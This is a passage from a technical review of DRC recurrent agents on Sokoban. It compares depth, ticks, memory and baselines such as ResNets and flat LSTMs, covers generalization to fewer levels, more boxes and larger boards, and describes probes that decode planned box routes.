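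To replicate the 2019 work, Taufeeque and colleagues trained five runs of each architecture for two billion steps and compared the results with curves extracted from the original paper. Their DRC(3,3) and their ResNet, the feedforward comparison network, were compatible with the originals, but their DRC(1,1) was not. They also reported that training was less stable than in 2019, with wide error bars and pronounced oscillations, and left the problem to future work.

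Some of that extra width comes from differences in plotting. The replication shades the range from the worst run to the best, while Guez and colleagues smoothed each run over five million steps and then shaded a 95% confidence interval around the average, which is normally narrower. These differences can't explain the oscillations in the median curve, and they don't explain the mismatch for DRC(1,1).

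The mismatch has several possible causes. The replication used a per-step penalty ten times as large, a different function in the output gate and some different training settings. Those settings were tuned on the ResNet and DRC(3,3), and nobody checked whether they suited the smallest network. The mismatch also affects comparisons with larger DRCs, because DRC(1,1) is their usual baseline. The advantage of DRC(3,3) over DRC(1,1) evidently depends on training details as well as on D and N.

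### The missing combinations

The 2019 comparison covers five points on a large grid:

| | 1 tick | 2 ticks | 3 ticks | 9 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | tested | – | – | tested |
| 2 layers | – | tested | – | – |
| 3 layers | – | – | tested | – |
| 9 layers | tested | – | – | – |

The most useful missing results are the solve rates for DRC(3,1) and DRC(1,3). Suppose, with invented numbers, that DRC(1,1) solves 90% of levels and DRC(3,3) solves 99%. If DRC(3,1) solved 98% and DRC(1,3) solved 91%, the extra layers would account for nearly all of the improvement. If those two scores were swapped, the extra ticks would. If both networks solved 91%, neither change would help much alone, and most of the improvement would come from combining them. The published results are compatible with any of these patterns.

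DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) are the one pair that differs only in ticks. Guez and colleagues plotted both curves but did not quantify the difference. Neither later group reports both networks: Bush and colleagues report only DRC(1,9), and Taufeeque and colleagues only DRC(1,1). Extra ticks may also help a single-layer network least, because every pass has to perform the same operation. Comparing DRC(3,1) with DRC(3,3) would be a better test of what ticks add to a network that people would want to use.

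Testing a wider DRC(1,9) would help explain why the 32-channel version does poorly. With about 56 channels, its one layer would have as many recurrent weights as the three layers of a DRC(3,3). It would also need about three times the computation, so even this comparison would change two things at once.

### A depth sweep without extra ticks

Anokhin and colleagues have since tested a range of layer counts at one tick, using networks modelled on the DRC. Their networks carry memory between environment steps and feed the top layer's output back to the first layer, but run the stack only once per step. A layer can contain several ConvLSTMs side by side, and the network adds their outputs together. This let the researchers use either more layers or larger ones while keeping the computation per step roughly constant. They trained networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers for 50 million steps, with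 three runs of each, and tested them on the unfiltered set.

At each of three computing budgets, the best network had four layers, and networks with two layers did almost as well. At the largest budget, the solve rates were 96.2% for one layer, 98.5% for two, 98.7% for four, 95.7% for eight and 88.6% for sixteen.

Because the budget was fixed, the deeper networks usually had narrower layers, so these figures don't show what happens when we simply add layers to a network, as in going from DRC(1,1) to DRC(3,1). But some networks at different budgets happen to have layers of the same make-up. Lining those up gives three comparisons in which the number of layers quadruples and the layers themselves stay the same size:

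| ConvLSTMs per layer | Channels in each | Shallower network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 layer: 86.0% (± 3.7) | 4 layers: 96.7% (± 0.7) |
| 2 | 64 | 2 layers: 91.9% (± 1.1) | 8 layers: 93.4% (± 3.8) |
| 1 | 64 | 4 layers: 92.7% (± 1.0) | 16 layers: 88.7% (± 1.7) |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. Going from one layer to four helps a great deal, even with no extra ticks. Going from two to eight makes no clear difference, and going from four to sixteen makes the network worse despite quadrupling its computation. If DRCs behave the same way, a DRC(3,1) would comfortably beat a DRC(1,1), and much of the advantage of DRC(3,3) over DRC(1,1) would come from its layers.

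The sweep also suggests that extra ticks aren't necessary for fast learning. The four-layer network at the smallest budget solved 92.7% of levels after 50 million steps, about the same as a DRC(3,3) at that stage (93% in the original curve, 91.3% in the *Thinker* reproduction). By a rough count from the layer sizes, it also does a similar amount of computation per step, but uses wider layers instead of repeated passes. With one ConvLSTM layer and one tick, going from 128 to 256 channels raised the solve rate from 86.0% to 93.2%, so the standard DRC(1,9) may perform poorly partly because it has only 32 channels.

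The poor results for eight and sixteen layers are less conclusive, because 50 million steps is early in training. In 2019, DRC(9,1) also lagged at first, but it caught up and eventually performed better on medium levels. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that training may be part of the problem, since the learning signal has to travel back through every layer at every step. They point out that similar networks without memory kept improving with depth, so depth alone doesn't make a network untrainable. But deep networks that are also recurrent may still be especially hard to train.

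Adding the first few layers may also help a true DRC less than it helps the 2026 networks. When Anokhin and colleagues wiped the memory of their one-layer networks at every step, the networks solved only 3% to 5% of levels. The memory-wiped DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels solved around 95%. It may have trained for much longer, but the output stage probably matters too. A DRC's large fully connected layer can combine distant parts of the board by itself. The 2026 networks pool the board into a summary first, so their recurrent layers have to do more of the computation.

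None of this measures the effect of N, which Anokhin and colleagues deliberately left out. *Looped Actor* (2026) studies an agent that varies the number of repeated passes according to the current state instead of fixing it in advance. There still appears to be no published sweep that varies D and N separately in a DRC.

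## Comparison with feedforward networks and flat LSTMs

To measure how much a DRC's grid of memory helps, researchers have trained other networks on the same levels, some with no memory and some with memory that isn't arranged as a grid. Comparing DRCs with each other can't isolate this effect, because every DRC carries such a grid from one environment step to the next.

### The baseline networks

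The simplest baseline in the 2019 study is a convolutional neural network (CNN) without memory. It starts like the DRC's encoder, shrinking the image to a 10×10 grid, and then adds more convolutions. The layer settings that Guez and colleagues list are inconsistent about the number of layers, but their total of 2,089,222 parameters exactly matches a network with nine layers, two with 32 channels and seven with 64.

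A ResNet, or residual network, adds a layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The Sokoban ResNet has nine sections, and each section computes:

```
x = conv( x )
x = x + conv( relu(x) )
x = x + conv( relu(x) )
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ResNet has nine sections of three convolutions each, making 27 in sequence. The first two sections have 32 channels and the other seven have 64. Guez and colleagues tried several ResNets on each game and kept the best one, so it is a serious baseline.

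The CNN and the ResNet are both *feedforward*, meaning they choose each move from the current picture alone. The picture shows the whole Sokoban board, so it contains enough information for perfect play. But a feedforward network loses whatever it has computed about a level after each move and has to compute it again.

The LSTM(3,3) keeps the DRC's three layers and three ticks but replaces the grid with a flat list of numbers. After the encoder, a fully connected layer reduces the 3,200 numbers of the encoded board to 200. Each LSTM layer keeps 200 cell values and 200 outputs, none of which belongs to a particular square. A ConvLSTM that learns to extend a route by one square can do so anywhere on the board, whereas a flat LSTM would have to learn that operation separately for each place.

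### Solve rates in 2019

Guez and colleagues report these solve rates on unfiltered test levels:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM(3,3) | 5% | 74% |

The DRC's lead is very large early in training and much smaller at the end, although the ResNet still fails about four times as often as the DRC. The ResNet starts behind the CNN and finishes ahead of it, so early rankings of these networks can be misleading. The flat LSTM has memory and repeated ticks but finishes well behind two networks that have neither, so recurrence alone is not enough for strong performance.

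Networks modeled on planning algorithms also solved fewer levels than the CNN and the ResNet. The Imagination-Augmented Agent solved 84%. ATreeC, which builds a tree of imagined future states, solved 57%, and a Value Iteration Network, which repeats one step of a classical planning method, solved 56%. A more recent agent, in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025), solved 13% of unseen Boxoban levels. That score isn't comparable with the others because the agent had to produce the whole solution in a single planning call, while the other networks run again before every move.

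### The ResNet and DRC(3,3) over two billion steps

The replication gives a more detailed picture of the two best networks. Its first version, by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, contains solve rates for one run of each, both trained on unfiltered levels:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
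|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

On unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) reached 95.4% after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million. The ResNet took one billion and two billion steps to reach the same scores, so a large part of the DRC's advantage is faster learning. The gap on medium levels also shrank, from 29 points to 17, but it was still wide when training ended. On the hard set, the final scores were 42.8% for DRC(3,3) and 26.2% for the ResNet.

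There is only weak evidence that recurrence helps especially with difficult levels. When both networks solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the ResNet was slightly better on medium ones, by 50.0% to 47.9%. When both solved 97.9%, the DRC was ahead by 66.6% to 59.4%. The second gap looks substantial, but the networks were matched on only 21 failures each in a 1,000-level test set, and chance alone could easily change that number by four or five. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted many more checkpoints and found that the two kinds of network followed almost the same curve. A ResNet that matches a DRC on easy levels roughly matches it on harder ones too, though it takes much longer to reach that performance. If the ResNet had learned only local habits, I would expect it to fall behind the DRC on harder levels, where such habits should fail more often.

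### Parameters and computation

In the replication, the ResNet has 3,068,421 parameters and DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125, so any advantage DRC(3,3) has over the ResNet can't be explained by a larger parameter count.

To compare computation, we can count the weights in the ResNet's convolutions. All of them use 4×4 kernels, and the input has three colour channels:

```
section 1       4×4×3×32  + 2 × (4×4×32×32)  =    34,304
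section 2       3 × (4×4×32×32)              =    49,152
section 3       4×4×32×64 + 2 × (4×4×64×64)  =   163,840
sections 4–9    6 × 3 × (4×4×64×64)          = 1,179,648

total = 1,426,944
```

Each weight takes part in one multiplication at each of the 100 squares, so an environment step takes about 143 million multiplications. We can check the layer sizes by adding the convolutions' 1,536 biases and the output network's 1,639,941 parameters to the weight count. The sum is 3,068,421, which matches the published total.

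The core of DRC(3,3) makes nine layer applications at about 14.9 million multiplications each, or about 134 million in all.

With the encoder and output networks included, the totals are about 144 million for the ResNet and 136 million for DRC(3,3), so the ResNet does about 6% more computation per step. It also has 2.4 times the parameters, so extra computation or parameters can't explain the DRC's lead. The ResNet applies 27 convolutions in a row, compared with nine layer applications in the DRC, and 27 is more than enough to carry information across the board.

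The same holds for the original study. Guez and colleagues reported 52.6 million parameters for their ResNet, but the layers they describe add up to about 3.2 million. The same counting method gives exactly their reported total for the CNN, so the 52.6 million is almost certainly one of the typographical errors they later acknowledged. Their ResNet needs about 194 million multiplications per step, more than the replication's, because its first section works on a larger 20×20 grid. The CNN is a weaker baseline because it has about as many parameters as their DRC(3,3) but does only a third of the computation.

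In 2019, Guez and colleagues tuned their training settings on DRCs, which could have favoured the DRC. The replication tuned them on both DRC(3,3) and the ResNet and found a similar gap, so this probably isn't the main explanation either.

Size can't explain the DRC's win over a larger ResNet, but the networks also differ in memory, gates, kernels and pooling. We also can't assume that the ResNet doesn't plan, since the replication later found signs of plans inside it. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the replication for the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore goes too far in presenting the win as a further demonstration that planning is useful.

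### Why DRC(1,1) falls below the ResNet

The smallest DRC loses to the ResNet on medium levels in the replication. In a later version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues put this down to its "lower parameter count". The numbers don't support that explanation very well:

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per step |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 17 million |
| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 136 million |
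| ResNet | 3.07 million | 144 million |

DRC(1,1) performs worse than the ResNet, but DRC(3,3) outperforms it. Going from DRC(1,1) to DRC(3,3) closes only 14% of the parameter gap with the ResNet, but raises computation from 12% of the ResNet's to 95%. If we had to choose between parameters and computation to explain the improvement, we would choose computation.

But computation isn't sufficient either. A DRC(1,9) has the same number of parameters as a DRC(1,1) and does about as much computation as a DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues' DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, compared with 87.8% for the replication's ResNet at the same point in training. The scores come from different laboratories, but the training schedule should have favoured the DRC(1,9) because its learning rate had already fallen to zero.

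Total parameter counts are misleading here because most of a DRC's parameters are in its output network. The recurrent core of DRC(1,1) has about 149,000 parameters, compared with 446,000 for DRC(3,3) and 1.43 million in the ResNet's convolutions. A more plausible version of the explanation is that DRC(1,1)'s core is too small, with too few weights, too little memory and too little computation.

Results from Anokhin and colleagues fit this view. Their smallest one-layer recurrent network also runs its layer only once per step, but it has 128 channels instead of 32. By a rough count from the layer sizes, it uses nearly the same amount of computation as the ResNet. It solved 86.0% of unfiltered levels after only 50 million steps, so a network with one layer and one tick isn't necessarily worse than a ResNet. The replication's DRC(1,1) also didn't match the 2019 learning curve, so the training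 set-up may be part of why it did worse.

### Memory across steps

If size doesn't explain why DRC(3,3) beats the ResNet, three other features of the DRC could explain it. The DRC keeps its memory between steps, reuses the same weights at every tick, and has a memory with the same spatial layout as the board. The ResNet lacks all three, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters.

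Anokhin and colleagues isolated memory. They trained each of their ConvLSTM designs in two versions, one that carries its state to the next environment step and one that starts every step from nothing. These networks run each layer once per step, so two networks with equal computation also have roughly equal numbers of convolutional weights. At the middle of their three computing budgets, four designs appear in both versions with exactly the same layers:

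| Layers | ConvLSTMs per layer | Channels in each | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 96.2% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 96.7% | 68.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| 16 | 1 | 64 | 88.7% | 84.1% |

Memory adds 57 points to the score of a two-layer network but only about five to that of a sixteen-layer one. At the largest budget, the sixteen-layer network scored higher without memory (93.0%) than with it (88.6%). Memory therefore seems to replace much of the computation that extra layers would otherwise do. A network with few layers can't finish analysing a level before its first move, but with memory it can continue during the next few moves.

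Depth doesn't fully compensate for the lack of memory, though. The best networks with memory solved 92.7%, 96.7% and 98.7% of levels at the three budgets, while the best ones without it solved 74.6%, 86.7% and 93.0%. The largest network without memory did about as well as the best small network with memory, but used roughly fifty times the computation.

There are two reasons not to apply these gaps directly to DRC(3,3) and the ResNet. First, a ConvLSTM has parts, such as the forget gate, that are useless without memory, so the memoryless versions waste some of their computation. Anokhin and colleagues checked for this effect with a simpler convolutional block and again found that networks with memory needed fewer layers. Second, they trained their networks for only 50 million steps. The replication's ResNet gained ten points between 100 million and two billion steps, so feedforward networks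 probably catch up considerably with longer training.

The memory-wiped DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to filter levels had a solve rate of around 95%, nearly as good as their ResNet's, with less than a tenth of the computation. They don't say how long they trained it, but the result suggests that memory is of limited use on most unfiltered levels, at least for a network with a large output stage.

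### Reusing the same weights

Shared weights could help because a network has less to learn if it can solve a problem by repeating one operation. *Looped Actor* tests this with an agent that has no memory between steps. The agent passes the board through the same small transformer block up to 16 times. The main comparison network has 16 blocks with separate weights, so it can do as much computation but has about 8 million parameters instead of 0.5 million.

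After 100 million steps, the looped agent solved about twice as many unfiltered Boxoban levels as the network with 16 separate blocks. An agent with only a single pass through one block learned almost nothing, and agents limited to four or eight passes also performed much worse. The benefit therefore comes from repeating the shared block many times, not just from having a small network.

The looped agent also beat a DRC(3,3) that the researchers had modified to start each step with an empty memory. This is a fair way to compare computation within a step, but it doesn't show that a looped transformer beats an ordinary DRC, which keeps its memory between steps.

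The evidence for sharing weights is less favourable among DRCs. DRC(9,1), which reuses no weights within a step, eventually matched or beat DRC(3,3), while DRC(1,9), which uses the same weights throughout, was the worst of the three. Sharing may still speed up learning, since DRC(9,1) started slowly. Faster learning could also explain much of the looped agent's advantage, since 100 million steps is early in training.

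The effects of memory and weight sharing are also hard to separate completely. The board barely changes between moves, so the next environment step is much like another tick, and a network with memory gets some of the benefit of repeating an operation even when N is 1.

### A memory shaped like the board

The flat LSTM provides the only direct evidence on whether the memory's spatial structure matters, and this evidence initially looks strong. LSTM(3,3) has three layers, three ticks and about 2.15 million parameters, slightly more than the 2.04 million that Guez and colleagues list for DRC(3,3). It solved 74% of levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. Guez and colleagues concluded that spatial memory contributes significantly to performance in these two-dimensional puzzles.

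The comparison is much less even in other respects. Going from LSTM(1,1) to LSTM(3,3) adds about 532,000 parameters per layer. A flat LSTM uses each weight once per tick, while a ConvLSTM uses each kernel weight at all 100 squares. Nine applications of a flat layer therefore take about 5 million multiplications, against 134 million for the DRC. The flat network's memory also holds only 1,200 numbers, compared with 19,200 for the DRC, and all its information about the board passes through a layer of 200 units. Any of these differences could make the flat network solve far fewer levels.

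Results on Atari games are more mixed. Guez and colleagues left out the compression step for these games, which gave the flat LSTM(3,3) 13.7 million parameters against the DRC's 2.9 million. DRC(3,3) did significantly better on two of the five games and about equally well on the other three. The DRC scores are averages of only two runs, but they suggest that a grid-shaped memory is more useful in some games than in others. It plausibly matters more in Sokoban because every box, wall and route has a definite place on a small grid.

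A fairer test would put a flat LSTM after the nine-layer CNN, which solved 92% of levels without any memory. The convolutions could then handle most of the spatial processing, and the LSTM would only have to carry information between steps. If that network still performed much worse than a DRC with similar computation, the shape of the memory would be a much more convincing explanation for the gap.

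## Training on few levels and solving unfamiliar ones

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on 900,000 levels and tested on new levels from the same generator. Those results don't measure how well a network would do if it were trained on far fewer levels, or tested on levels unlike its training levels.

"Data efficiency" can mean needing few environment steps, which is the learning speed that the solve-rate curves measure, or needing few distinct levels. An agent can take many steps on few levels because it can replay them. At 40 steps per episode, a billion environment steps make 25 million episodes. That is about 28 attempts per level with 900,000 levels, but 25,000 per level with 1,000, so a network trained on the smaller set could memorize the solutions. To do well on new levels, it has to learn something that transfers between levels.

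### Fewer training levels

Guez and colleagues trained separate copies of DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on all 900,000 unfiltered training levels, on 10,000 of them, and on 1,000. They cycled through the available levels repeatedly during training and tested every network on the same set. They measured memorization by the *generalization gap*, the solve rate on training levels minus the solve rate on test levels. The gap is large if a network has only memorized solutions and near zero if its method works equally well on new levels.

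With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) had the smaller gap and the higher test score at all three training-set sizes, and its gap grew much more slowly as the number of levels fell.

DRC(1,1) solved at most 66.5% of the test levels, since its score on them was 33.5 points lower than on its training levels. Yet the DRC(1,1) used to filter the medium levels solved around 95% of unfiltered levels, even with its memory wiped at every step. A network of this design can therefore play such levels well, but it seems to need many more training levels to learn how.

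Guez and colleagues called this result surprising from the viewpoint of classical statistics, in which a model with more parameters should generalize worse because it has more room to memorize. They noted, however, that it fits findings from supervised learning, where very large networks often generalize well. DRC(3,3) has only about 17% more parameters than the smaller network in the 2019 count, so comparing the two is a weak test of the classical view. The result probably has more to do with what the networks compute than with how much they can store.

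One possible but untested explanation is that a DRC(1,1) relies more on its output network, which, unlike the convolutions, has to learn about each part of the board separately. The agent would then need to train on more levels to cover the same situations.

### Why 1,000 levels also lower the training score

The networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than the networks trained on more levels did of theirs, even though a small training set is usually easy to fit.

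Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Unlike a supervised learner, a reinforcement learning agent isn't given the right answers, so it can memorize a level only if it finds a solution by trial and error. They suggest that a large set of levels provides a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the agent for harder ones.

The curriculum probably comes from the number of easy levels. Their share can't explain it, because 1,000 levels picked at random should contain roughly the same mix as the full set. If one level in fifty were easy enough for a beginner, the full set would have 18,000 such levels and the small set would have 20. The practical way to get better at all 18,000 is to learn something general, such as keeping boxes out of corners. A network can memorize 20 solutions without becoming better prepared for slightly harder levels.

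The generalization gap is a poor measure when training goes badly. A network that solves no levels has a gap of zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the test score.

Guez and colleagues also trained both networks by imitation, so that neither had to explore. The networks learned to predict the moves an expert policy made on the training levels. On small datasets, they made similar numbers of errors on the training data, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on test levels. Its advantage with few levels therefore doesn't depend on being better at finding solutions by trial and error.

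The imitation result is the study's best evidence that the networks differ in how well they generalize, because it compares them at about the same training error. But Guez and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it, and predicting moves accurately doesn't guarantee solving levels. A network that picks the right move 99% of the time still makes at least one mistake in about a quarter of 30-move solutions, and one wrong move can make a Sokoban level unsolvable.

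The reinforcement-learning experiment was repeated in Boxworld, the game of collecting keys in the right order, with about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels. The results were "remarkably similar". The pattern is therefore not specific to the Boxoban levels, although Boxworld is also a grid puzzle in which a wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

### More boxes than in training

Guez and colleagues also tested networks trained with the usual four boxes on levels with up to seven, keeping the grid the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) still solved over 90% of levels, a loss of 3.5 points, while DRC(1,1) fell below 80%, a loss of 18.5 points. The Imagination-Augmented Agent, which uses a learned simulator of the game, lost the most of the three, at 34 points, a figure Guez and colleagues cite from the original 2017 study of that agent.

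Some of the difference between the two DRCs needs no special explanation, because an agent that makes more mistakes with four boxes will also make more with seven. As a rough baseline, suppose that each box has the same small chance of going wrong, whatever happens to the others, and that one failure loses the level. Then:

```
solve rate with 7 boxes = (solve rate with 4 boxes)^(7/4)
```

If each box carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent that solves 99% of four-box levels would solve 98.3% with seven boxes, a loss of 0.7 points. An agent that starts at 95% would drop to 91.4%, a loss of 3.6 points. If these were the starting scores of DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), both networks lost about five times as much as this calculation gives. Larger losses make sense because boxes get in each other's way. With those starting scores, the extra boxes would have hurt both networks in about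 the same proportion, and DRC(1,1) would have lost more points mainly because it was weaker to begin with.

That conclusion depends on DRC(1,1)'s starting score, which Guez and colleagues don't state. If it was 97%, the loss would be more than eight times the baseline, and the extra boxes would have hurt DRC(1,1) disproportionately. The test clearly shows that DRC(3,3) plays better with seven boxes, but it is less clear whether it also adapts better to the change.

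Bush and colleagues suggest why a DRC(3,3) handles extra boxes so well. They decoded the routes that their agent planned for the boxes in five handmade levels, three with five boxes and two with six, and found that the plans still connected boxes to targets. The agent may have learned a procedure for tracing routes between boxes and targets, which would work on additional boxes without any change. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is a few examples from one network, and they didn't check whether a DRC(1,1)'s plans stop connecting boxes to targets when boxes are added.

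### Better generalization or better play

Harder levels provide another test of whether DRC(3,3) has learned a more general method than other networks. If it has, it should do better on hard levels than a network that matches it on easy ones.

The replication shows little sign of this. As the comparison with the ResNet showed, checkpoints of the two networks that score about equally on easy levels also score about equally on harder ones. DRC(1,1) did somewhat worse in the same comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a slight exception and mention their trouble reproducing its 2019 learning curve, so the way they trained it may be the cause.

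So DRC(3,3) seems to do better on hard levels than an equally trained ResNet mostly because it is further along the same path.

This doesn't contradict the results with 10,000 levels, because the two experiments vary different things. The replication trained all its networks on 900,000 levels, too many for memorization to help much, and then tested them on harder levels. The 2019 experiment tested networks on levels no harder than their training levels, but trained some of them on very few. Architecture might strongly affect how many levels a network needs to learn a general method, but have little effect on how well that method works on harder levels. This interpretation best fits both sets of results, but the comparison is limited because Guez and colleagues don't report training a ResNet on the smaller sets.

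Even if DRC(3,3) generalizes better than DRC(1,1), we can't attribute that to its depth, because the two networks also differ in ticks, parameters, memory and computation. Bush and colleagues write that Guez and colleagues showed ticks improve generalization, but the generalization tests compared only these two networks, so the improvement could equally come from the layers. The tests did not include DRC(1,9) or DRC(9,1), which would have helped separate the effects of layers and ticks.

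A better experiment would train DRC(3,1), DRC(1,3) and DRC(3,3) on the same 10,000 levels and compare their test scores when their training scores are equal. If the gap between training and test scores were small for DRC(3,1) and large for DRC(1,3), depth would be a more likely cause of the better generalization than extra ticks. Adding a ResNet would show whether recurrence matters.

### Larger grids

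The output network is the only part of a trained DRC that requires a fixed board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes in a DRC(3,3) and left the recurrent weights unchanged.

The replacement uses four probes, one for each direction, to score the top layer's output at every square for whether the agent is about to move that way. It then combines the scores across the board, using their average, their maximum and the share of squares with a positive score. The researchers fitted this combination on 3,000 Boxoban levels to choose the same moves as the original output network. It matched the original on only 78% of moves in medium levels, so the patched network is an imperfect copy even at the usual size.

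They tested it on levels that Borgar Porsteinsson had collected online, allowing 1,000 steps on large levels instead of 120:

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

Size only partly explains the low scores on large boards. The patched network failed on more than half of the levels that fit within 10×10, and large levels often have more boxes and harder puzzles. Results also varied widely between collections. The network solved 87% of "Dimitri & Yorick", a set of small levels made for children, but none of the 50 levels in the set called "Sokoban". The sets on which it scored zero were also challenging for the researchers.

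Still, the DRC(3,3) solved boards as large as 18×21 and 14×27, nearly four times the area of the 10×10 Boxoban levels it trained on. A network that had only memorized what to do at particular places on a 10×10 board couldn't do this, so much of what the DRC(3,3) learned must be in its recurrent layers, in a form that works anywhere on a board. Taufeeque and colleagues extended only this configuration, so we can't tell from the solve counts how D or N affects the results. A DRC(1,1) or DRC(9,1) with the same kind of output might do better or worse.

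The researchers also built zig-zag levels to test the agent on long but simple puzzles. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, and adding lanes makes the route longer. The DRC(3,3) solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15. It failed from 16×16 upward, where it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route.

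Thinking steps didn't help, however many it got, so the network wasn't simply short of time.

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues traced failures on large boards to fading activations. The network represents a planned route as high activations along the squares it crosses, and extends the route from square to square. On a 40×40 level, the activations died away after 10 to 15 squares. If, for example, each extension kept 90% of the previous square's strength, the signal would fall to 21% after 15 squares and 4% after 30. On the 8×8 playing areas used in training, targets and boxes are rarely far apart, so the kernels only had to be strong enough for fairly short routes.

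The researchers then multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. With this change, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of another test level, which it had previously solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30. Because the output probes stayed the same, this suggests the earlier failures came from the recurrent layers.

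Strengthening the kernels also caused problems. According to the study's main text, the network solves a 40×40 level when the kernels are scaled by 1.4, but according to its appendix, the factor that works is 1.2. The appendix shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, unable to drop a wrong route while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A signal that never fades probably preserves bad routes as well as good ones. On much larger levels, even the strengthened network's plans faded before they reached the target.

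## How the three-layer, three-tick network builds a plan

A DRC(3,3) applies a ConvLSTM layer nine times before each move, but we can't infer from solve rates what those applications do. If the network plans, its ticks might gradually lengthen a planned route, while its layers might hold different parts of the plan or turn the plan into a move. DRC(3,3) is the only configuration that researchers have examined closely enough to check this. The evidence comes from two separately trained networks, one from Bush and colleagues and one from the replication.

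### Reading a direction from one square

Bush and colleagues asked, for each square of a level, which way the agent will next push a box off that square. In the toy level, where the best solution pushes the box right, right and down, the answer is "right" for the box's starting square and the next one, "down" for the square above the target, and "never" for every other square. They got the correct answers by watching the agent play the rest of the level.

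A probe has to predict the answer from the network's activations before any of this happens. It takes the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds at a square, *g*, and computes a score for each of the five possible answers:

score for answer k = w_k · g

Training sets the weights *w*, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. For example, if g had only two numbers, (0.8, −0.1), and the weights were (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 2) for "down", the scores would be 1.6 and −0.2, so the probe would predict "right".

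An intervention then changes the activations to test whether the network uses this information. Adding the weights for "down" to *g* gives (0.8, 1.9), which raises the score for "down" to 3.8. If the network uses the information, the box should now go down.

### Plans in Bush and colleagues' agent

Bush and colleagues trained such probes for the direction of the boxes, and others for the direction in which the player will next step onto each square. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer. The macro F1 averages this score over the five answers, giving each the same weight.

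The table shows the macro F1 for each layer, calculated from the scores they list for each answer, along with the success rates of their interventions:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction, macro F1 | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| Player direction, macro F1 | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| Box takes the longer route after intervention | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |
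| Player takes the longer route after intervention | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |

A probe given only the picture of a square scored 25% for box direction, while one given the second layer's activations at that square scored 93%, so the activations contain far more information about the future than the picture does. Giving the probes the surrounding 3×3 patch raised the picture's score to 52%, but the second layer's score rose only to 95%. The network therefore keeps most of its information about a square at the matching place in its memory.

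The plan is more like a map with arrows than a list of moves, because it gives each box's route but not the order in which the agent will move the boxes. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire cell state, but did only slightly better than with the picture alone.

Researchers tested whether plans improve with computation by giving the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels and reading its plan after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the plans predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy. This measure compares the plan with the agent's behaviour, not with a correct solution, so it would also rise if the agent settled firmly on a bad plan.

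A test with corridors gives better evidence that the additional ticks extend the plan. Each level has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. Each additional four squares required about one more thinking step, which is three ticks. In the examples Bush and colleagues visualized, the planned path grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first push changed once the path reached the entrance.

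The interventions in the table used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and a direction that pointed into the long route, and counted as successes only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and random vectors 4.1%. The first-layer result for boxes is much weaker. Random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely, so the comparisons for the player are less precise than the high success rates suggest.

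### The box-direction probe on hard levels

The levels with two routes are handmade and fairly simple. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on the hard Boxoban set. Their box-direction probe uses both the cell state and the output of all three layers, 192 numbers per square. It reached an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

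They also used a more precise intervention. For a direction with weights *p* and activations *h*, it makes the smallest change that raises the direction's score to a chosen level α:

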